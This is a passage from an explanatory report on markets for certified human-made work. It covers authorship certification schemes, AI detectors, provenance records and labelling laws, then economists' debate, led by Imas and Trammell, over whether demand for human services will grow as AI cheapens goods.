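| Authors Guild (US) | Authors and publishers | Signed licence and proof of identity | Over 3,000 authors and 5,000 titles by early 2026 |
| Society of Authors (UK) | Members | Signed declaration | Over 1,400 authors and 2,000 books by September 2026 |
| Writers' Union of Canada | Members, for books with one author | Signed declaration | Close to 100 authors by the morning after launch |
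| Books by People (UK) | Publishers | Review of drafts, writing process and text | Five publishers, with the first marked books due by the end of 2026 |

The American figures come from Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* and the British ones from *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026). They are small relative to the market. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 4.17 million titles with ISBNs came out in the US in 2025, more than 800 times the number the Guild had certified. Readers can't infer anything from a missing mark, because nearly all human-written books lack one too.

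### Promises, drafts, detectors and file records

A signed declaration costs almost nothing, but it deters cheats only if they expect to be caught. Suppose an author could earn an extra $2,000 by falsely claiming to have written a book, with a 1% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $200,000 to make lying unprofitable on average. If the organiser also audited 5% of titles at random and caught every cheat among them, a penalty of about $40,000 would be enough.

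People sometimes lie on such declarations. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* recalls a cover artist who swore that a picture was not AI-assisted when it was. The same article describes the Authenticity Initiative, which charges authors $50 a year for a seal and some promotional help if they pledge not to use AI-generated content. The Guild responds to the risk of false declarations by saying that publishers already rely on authors' signed promises that their books are original. *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), by an organiser of the Canadian scheme in the newsletter The Book (and Bird) Room, describes the label as a promise to readers rather than proof.

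Audits of drafts are harder to cheat, because a novel written over two years usually leaves notes, abandoned chapters and an editor's comments. But AI that can write a novel can also write plausible earlier drafts of it. Drafts are better evidence if someone else, such as an editor or agent, received them at the time. This favours authors with publishers over self-published authors, who face most of the undisclosed AI competition.

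Detection software needs only the finished text. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, the publisher Hachette dropped a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, in 2026 after outside analysts concluded that AI had produced most of it. But the Guild knows of no truly reliable test. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) argues that some detectors work but miss text from models fine-tuned (given extra training) on high-quality books. Cheats can also run a detector and revise the text until it passes. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of human writing would reject 50 of 5,000 honest books, and each rejection would look like an accusation. It would be safer to use detectors to choose which authors to ask for drafts.

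Provenance records are logs attached to a file that show where it came from. In the main standard, C2PA, a camera or editing program records what it did, calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs the record with a secret key. If someone changes the file without updating the record, the code no longer matches. The record shows which devices and programs handled the file, but not who had the ideas. Someone could photograph an AI image on a screen, or retype an AI's story into a program that logs keystrokes. Many websites also strip these records from uploaded files, so a missing record proves little. Provenance records are most useful for news photographs, where the main question is whether a camera took the picture.

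### What the law requires

No law in the European Union requires a "human-made" label, but the AI Act has required labels on some AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. According to *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026), providers of generative AI must mark its output in a form software can read. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives the start date as 2 December 2026, probably because AI systems already on sale in August had until then to add the machine-readable marks.

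Neither duty would require a notice on the cover of an AI-written novel. Fiction is not normally text on a matter of public interest, and even a news article is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Certifiers could still use the machine-readable marks, but would find them in a manuscript only if the author had used an AI system that adds them and the marks had survived editing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text.

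China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and also cover the platforms where content appears. AI services must put hidden labels in the files they generate and visible ones on content that could mislead the public. People who post AI content must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell users whether a post is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being so.

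In the US, the Authors Guild has campaigned since 2023 for a law requiring labels on AI-generated content, and it offers its own mark in the meantime. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* cites a proposal that would not need a new law. Under it, the Federal Trade Commission would treat hidden AI authorship as a misleading omission when it matters to consumers.

### Labelling AI work or certifying human work

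A law that requires labels on AI work helps human makers even if they do nothing. If half the AI makers in the earlier example obey it, 25 unlabelled AI works remain for every 50 human ones, and the price of unlabelled work rises from $80 to $87. If two-thirds obey, the price reaches $90, and the maker with costs of $90 can stay. With certificates, human makers have to apply, and those who don't may lose income as others get certified.

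A law requiring labels on AI-made work relies on disclosure by the people who gain most from staying silent. Buyers also have to guess whether an unlabelled work is human-made or comes from someone who broke the law. A certificate lets honest makers remove that doubt, as long as few cheats can get one.

Labels can help buyers even if they give little information. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) simulated a market in which people chose AI systems without knowing which were bad. Even a simple badge with partial information could reduce harmful choices if it reliably flagged the bad systems. However, those systems were worse at their job, while a label identifying a book as AI-written doesn't show whether the book is good.

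### When people and AI share the work

Much work is part human and part AI-made. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that 17.1% of the novels contained some AI text, up to a quarter of the book, and that these novels made 16.2% of revenue. A quarter of an 80,000-word novel is 20,000 words, far more than the trifling amount the Guild allows. An author who wrote the other 60,000 words would be refused a certificate, just as someone who wrote none of the book would be.

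One alternative is to publish the human share as a percentage. Jovanovska, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece*, showed five artists and content creators videos of an imaginary program, ArtSplit, that did this. The researchers invented the percentages to provoke discussion. ArtSplit gave 55% of the ownership to an artist who typed a prompt (30 points) and uploaded reference pictures (25 points), and the same 55% to an artist who did both and then refined the result.

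The two content creators thought that was unfair, because the second artist had done more work, but they broadly accepted that a program could measure ownership. The three academic artists doubted it. One asked what could justify counting a prompt as 20% of the work instead of 30%. Another pointed out that image generators are partly random, so an artist may get the right picture on the first attempt or the tenth. She or he added that the AI's extra attempts don't make it more of an author. The third objected to dividing the work into steps at all, because an artist's idea keeps changing until the piece is finished.

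Most of the five thought authorship belonged to whoever came up with the concept, which the program couldn't observe. Scoring contribution as a percentage could also reward the wrong behaviour, since experienced artists may need fewer prompts and so score lower, while others could raise their score with pointless edits. None of the five said they would keep working on a picture they were happy with just to raise their score.

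Five people can't represent artists in general, but their objections apply to other professions too. If a lawyer finds the one dangerous clause in a contract that AI drafted, the lawyer may have written 1% of the words and provided most of the value. The client would learn more from a description of who did what than from a percentage. For example, the description could say that AI wrote the draft and that a named lawyer checked every clause and is liable for mistakes. One of the academic artists noted that authorship hardly matters for purely functional work, such as a picture of a frog to illustrate an article. For such work, even a perfect measure of the human share might not affect the price.

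### Whether certified work sells for more

There is no good evidence yet that certified work sells for more. The schemes report how many authors and books have joined, but not whether prices or sales changed, and Books by People's first marked books were not due until the end of 2026. Chen and colleagues, who studied the AI Art Turing Test, call for research on whether reliable disclosure changes what people will pay, but their data include no purchases.

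In Chakrabarty and colleagues' data, the average book with no detected AI text earned about twice as much as the average book with substantial AI text. But readers saw no label on either kind, so certification can't explain the difference. The books without AI text may have been better, or their authors may already have had more readers.

Authors' willingness to join isn't evidence of a large premium either, because the Guild charges only $10. An author who earns $3.50 a copy recovers that with three extra sales. A bookseller could run a better test by showing the mark to a random half of the people who view a certified book, then comparing how many in each half buy it and at what price.

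## Whether demand for human work can grow across the economy

Even if some buyers pay extra for a certified novel or a unique print, few people could make a living from that alone. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues that as AI makes most products cheap, people will spend more of their money on goods and services whose value depends partly on being provided by a person. Imas calls this the relational sector. It includes art, but most of it is everyday work such as nursing, teaching, childcare and hospitality.

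### How cheaper goods could raise demand for people

The argument is that when AI automates the production of something, its price falls and buyers have money left over. Their real income, which is what their money can buy, has risen even if their pay has not. They spend the extra on whatever people want more of as they get richer, and Imas expects much of that spending to go to human services.

That last step depends on income elasticity, the percentage change in spending on a good when income rises by 1%. If a household's income rises by 10% and its spending on restaurants rises by 15%, the elasticity is 1.5. Goods with an elasticity above 1 take a growing share of spending as people get richer. Food's share shrinks because people can eat only so much. Imas points out that about 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, even though farms produce far more. Workers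 moved into factories and later into services.

A second effect, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, can raise spending on services even if nobody wants more of them. Suppose factory workers and barbers both earn $20 an hour. In an hour, a factory worker makes two shirts and a barber gives two haircuts, so each shirt or haircut costs $10 in labour. Better machines then let factory workers make four shirts an hour, and their pay doubles to $40. Barbershops must also pay $40 or lose their staff, so a haircut now costs $20 in labour, while a shirt still costs $10. Imas thinks this would be welcome in an automated economy, because the extra spending on services would keep people employed.

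But barbers' pay rises in this example because factories compete for the same workers. If factories no longer need workers, that competition ends, and barbers' pay depends on how much customers want a person to cut their hair. Haircuts would still become more expensive relative to shirts as shirts got cheaper, but barbers might not earn more.

### A household that spends $100

Suppose a household has $100 a week and spends $60 on goods that AI can make and $40 on human services. If the price of the goods falls by three-quarters, the same goods cost $15 and the household has $45 left over. If it spends $30 of that on services and the rest on more goods, services rise from 40% of its spending to 70%.

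This assumes that the household still earns $100. The table shows what happens if automation also cuts its wages. The household first buys everything it used to buy, then divides what is left in the same way. With only $40, it can't afford all of that, so it keeps buying the goods and cuts back on services.

| Weekly income | Spent on goods | Spent on human services | Services' share |
|---|---|---|---|
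| $100, before prices fall | $60 | $40 | 40% |
| $100 | $30 | $70 | 70% |
| $80 | $23 | $57 | 71% |
| $55 | $15 | $40 | 73% |
| $40 | $15 | $25 | 63% |

With $55 a week, the household spends a larger share on services than it does with $100, but no more in dollars than it did before AI. A rising share is therefore weak evidence that demand for human work has grown.

The wages this household loses become someone else's income. If the owners of AI receive the missing $45 and spend two-thirds of it on human services, total spending on services is still $70. If they spend it all on data centres, the total stays at $40.

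Imas concedes that labour's share of all income may fall even if the relational sector grows. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which models public services as the labour-intensive sector, shows why. The economy's labour share is the average of its sectors' labour shares, weighted by sector size. Suppose wages make up half of spending on goods and three-quarters of spending on services. When services are 40% of spending, labour receives 60% of income, roughly its historical share. If services grow to 70% of spending and goods need no workers, labour receives 52.5%. Services would have to reach 80% of spending to bring labour's share back to 60%.

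### Evidence from past growth

Imas relies on an estimate that income effects explain over 75% of structural change, the movement of work from farming to manufacturing and then to services. The estimate comes from *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021), which separates the effect of rising incomes from the effect of changing prices, which includes the Baumol effect. The paper uses household spending data from the US and India and post-war data from 39 countries.

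In a 2019 draft of their paper, Comin and colleagues attributed over 75% of the employment shift their model predicts to income effects. They put the share at over 73% in a 2020 draft, and the published abstract gives only "the bulk". They also acknowledge that the economist Timo Boppart had earlier found demand and supply about equally important.

A bigger difficulty is that the main estimates divide the economy into only agriculture, manufacturing and services. Services include online banking as well as nursing, so people can want more services without wanting more human contact.

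*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) comes closer by calculating how much of each product's price pays for labour anywhere in its supply chain. Richer American households buy a more labour-intensive mix of products. In a 2018 draft, Hubmer estimated that labour's share of what households buy was 6–8 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of income than at the 10th. The measure still counts labour that customers may not care about. It includes a hotel accountant's work as well as a receptionist's, though guests would hardly notice if software did the accounts.

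Hubmer also found that until the early 1980s this taste for labour-intensive products offset the replacement of labour by machines, and labour's share of income stayed fairly stable. Equipment then began getting cheaper more quickly, and between 1982 and 2007 labour's share fell by 5.3 percentage points. Imas notes that some economists attribute the recent fall to changes in accounting. If the fall is real, labour's share of income can shrink even while people shift their spending towards labour-intensive products.

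### Paying for what others cannot have

Imas argues that demand for exclusive things keeps growing with income because people never have enough status, though they may eventually have enough clothes. Imas and Madarasz (2023) tested part of this idea in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*. The doubling of offers mentioned earlier comes from their first experiment, in which 118 people came to a laboratory where they might buy a custom T-shirt. In some groups, an experimenter rolled a die to decide who would get no chance to bid. The median bid was $5 in those groups and $2.50 in the others. When 100 people bid online for a print of a painting, the prospect of exclusion raised the median bid less, from $4 to $6.

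In another online experiment, people offered more for the print as the number of others who might miss out increased. This effect disappeared when people knew that the others wanted the print no more than they did. The effect therefore depended on others wanting the print, not just on the chance that they would miss out, which supports Imas's account of status.

None of these experiments varied whether a person or a machine made the product, so they don't show that the desire for exclusivity favors human work. A company could exploit the same desire by limiting sales of a machine-made handbag. Imas links exclusivity to human work using the later experiment with Mandel, in which being the only copy added about twice as much to the value of a human-made print as to an AI-made one. But that is one result about art, and patients don't usually value a nurse more because other patients can't have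 one.

### New things to buy

Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, expects demand for human work to slow the decline in labour's share of income but not to stop it. Trammell's essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), first explains how labour could win. Let *u* be the satisfaction people get from *K* units of machine-made goods and *L* units of human services:

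*u* = *N* × (1 − e^(−*K* ÷ *N*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

*N* is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide in any quantity, and it rises only when someone invents new kinds of goods. Human services can provide at most 1. Suppose *L* stays at 1, because the number of people is limited, while *K* grows from 10 to 100. If people divide their money so that the last dollar spent on each kind of product is equally satisfying, human services take these shares of spending:

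| Machine-made goods (*K*) | No new goods (*N* stays at 10) | New goods keep pace (*N* = *K*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

If no new goods appear, people eventually gain so little from another machine-made item that they spend almost all their money on human services, even though they like those services only mildly. They spend almost nothing on human services if enough new goods appear.

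Trammell thinks the right-hand column is closer to what has happened so far. In Patel's 2026 podcast *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he imagined an economist in medieval Mongolia who predicts that people will one day have all the horses, yoghurt and yurts they want, and will spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. According to Forethought, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in those industries come to less than 0.6% of GDP.

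In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell also objected to treating today's rich as a guide to future spending. Imas had cited a 2022 survey in which the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, with larger ratios for eating out, entertainment and education. Those households were choosing among the products that existed in 2022. Someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income would have been a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 a year spends money now.

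Human services also take customers' time, which doesn't increase as goods get cheaper. Trammell argues that people who prefer a driverless taxi wouldn't take a ride with a human driver even if it were free. Live theatre could lose its audience in the same way if other entertainment became good enough.

Imas answered that singers are the wrong comparison. A doctor's job would be more typical of relational work. AI might do most of the tasks, while patients pay extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them. Education, care, hospitality and similar work already employ nearly 50 million Americans. But employers need most of those people because machines can't yet do their jobs, so we can't infer from that number how many customers would still want them if machines could.

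In the podcast, Imas accepted that labour's share could fall to zero if new machine-made products kept arriving quickly and new human services did not. The essay had expressed more confidence that labour would keep a substantial share. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast people and AI will invent new things to buy, which nobody can measure yet.

### Whether customers would insist on a person

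People gave up horses for cars because they cared only about getting where they wanted to go. Imas's argument works only if customers care about the person doing the work as well as the result. Imas says economists have little data on this and proposes collecting it for each job by asking people what they would pay if machines did everything and what they would pay if a person still did one particular task.

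The evidence varies by product. People often chose human emotional support even when they rated AI's replies higher, but buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's games market paid no detectable premium for human work. Some people have formed emotional bonds with AI companions such as Replika. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that companions fill a gap where no person was available, whereas a therapist's clients also pay for someone who chooses to attend to them and is accountable. But someone who tries an AI companion because they can't find a therapist may no longer want a therapist when one becomes available.

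Imas suggests that evolution might preserve the taste for human company, since people who prefer it are more likely to find a partner and have children. Even if that is right, the effect would take many generations and would not help anyone whose job is at risk now.

Starbucks is Imas's main example from business. The company automated more of its coffee-making and ran its shops with fewer workers, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats led more customers to stay. But ceramic cups and better seats don't require baristas, and more staff may also have shortened queues.

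Starbucks still promises to expand AI wherever it helps staff serve customers, according to a statement quoted in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope* (Lichtenberg, 2026). To measure what a barista's presence is worth, the company would have to compare shops with baristas to shops without them, keeping seats, prices and waiting times the same.

Live concerts are a similar case. In *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it*, Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) connect cheap machine-made output with the record 159 million people who went to Live Nation's shows in 2025. For the first time, most of them attended outside the United States, so the company's growth abroad may explain much of the record. Many fans also go to see a particular star, and their spending does little for other musicians.

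### Who would have the money to spend

Imas told Lichtenberg that the hopeful outcome depends on the speed of change. If AI displaces people faster than they can find other work, many of them won't be able to afford human services, as in the lower rows of the household table. Even slow change can leave people worse off. Imas told Patel that replacing telephone operators took about 20 years, and that the operators found other jobs at lower pay.

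The owners of AI could make up for lost spending, but they may prefer to invest. Patel cited Mark Zuckerberg, who pays martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which spends its money on data centres. Trammell added that people who never tire of accumulating capital save the most, so in the long run they own most of the wealth and their tastes shape what the economy produces. Imas expects the return on capital to fall as it becomes plentiful, which would encourage the rich to spend more, and points out that past industrialists eventually paid for things like libraries.

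Governments could also spread the gains by taxing them or by giving everyone shares in companies, so that households could keep buying human services after their wages fell. Imas is less hopeful about poorer countries, many of which rely on making goods that AI could make cheaply elsewhere.

### Whether this demand rewards expertise

A growing relational sector might not make experts better off. Imas told Lichtenberg that Starbucks workers are neither performers nor artists, and that customers value them simply as human beings. If so, almost anyone can supply what the customers want, and people who lose other jobs will compete for this work.

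Suppose 100 workers each earn $100 a week, 60 by making goods and 40 by providing services. AI replaces the 60, who all move into services, while total spending on services rises from $4,000 to $7,000 a week, as in the household example. Demand for human services has grown by 75%, but each worker now earns $70 a week, including the 40 who already worked in services. They can all still buy more than before, because goods cost a quarter of what they did and services cost 30% less.

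Experts avoid this only if customers want something that newcomers can't supply. Some relational work needs expertise. An experienced therapist knows when a silent patient is in danger, and a good teacher can see why a child is stuck. If AI could supply those insights to any caring person through an earpiece, clients might still prefer the experienced therapist, but no experiment described so far has measured how much more they would pay.

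A surgeon's position is different, because a patient under anaesthetic doesn't benefit from the surgeon's company. The patient pays for judgement and skill, and would have good reason to choose a machine that got better results. The surgeon could still explain the options beforehand and comfort the family afterwards, but a nurse might do both just as well. In Autor and Thompson's model, when a job loses its expert tasks and keeps the others, more people can do it and its pay falls.

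The law may protect surgeons for longer than patients' preferences do, because *Human-Provenance Verification* notes that some rules require a licensed person to take responsibility even when AI does the work. Trammell expects such rules to be temporary. If they end, spending on human care could keep rising for decades while the gap between a doctor's pay and a care assistant's shrinks.
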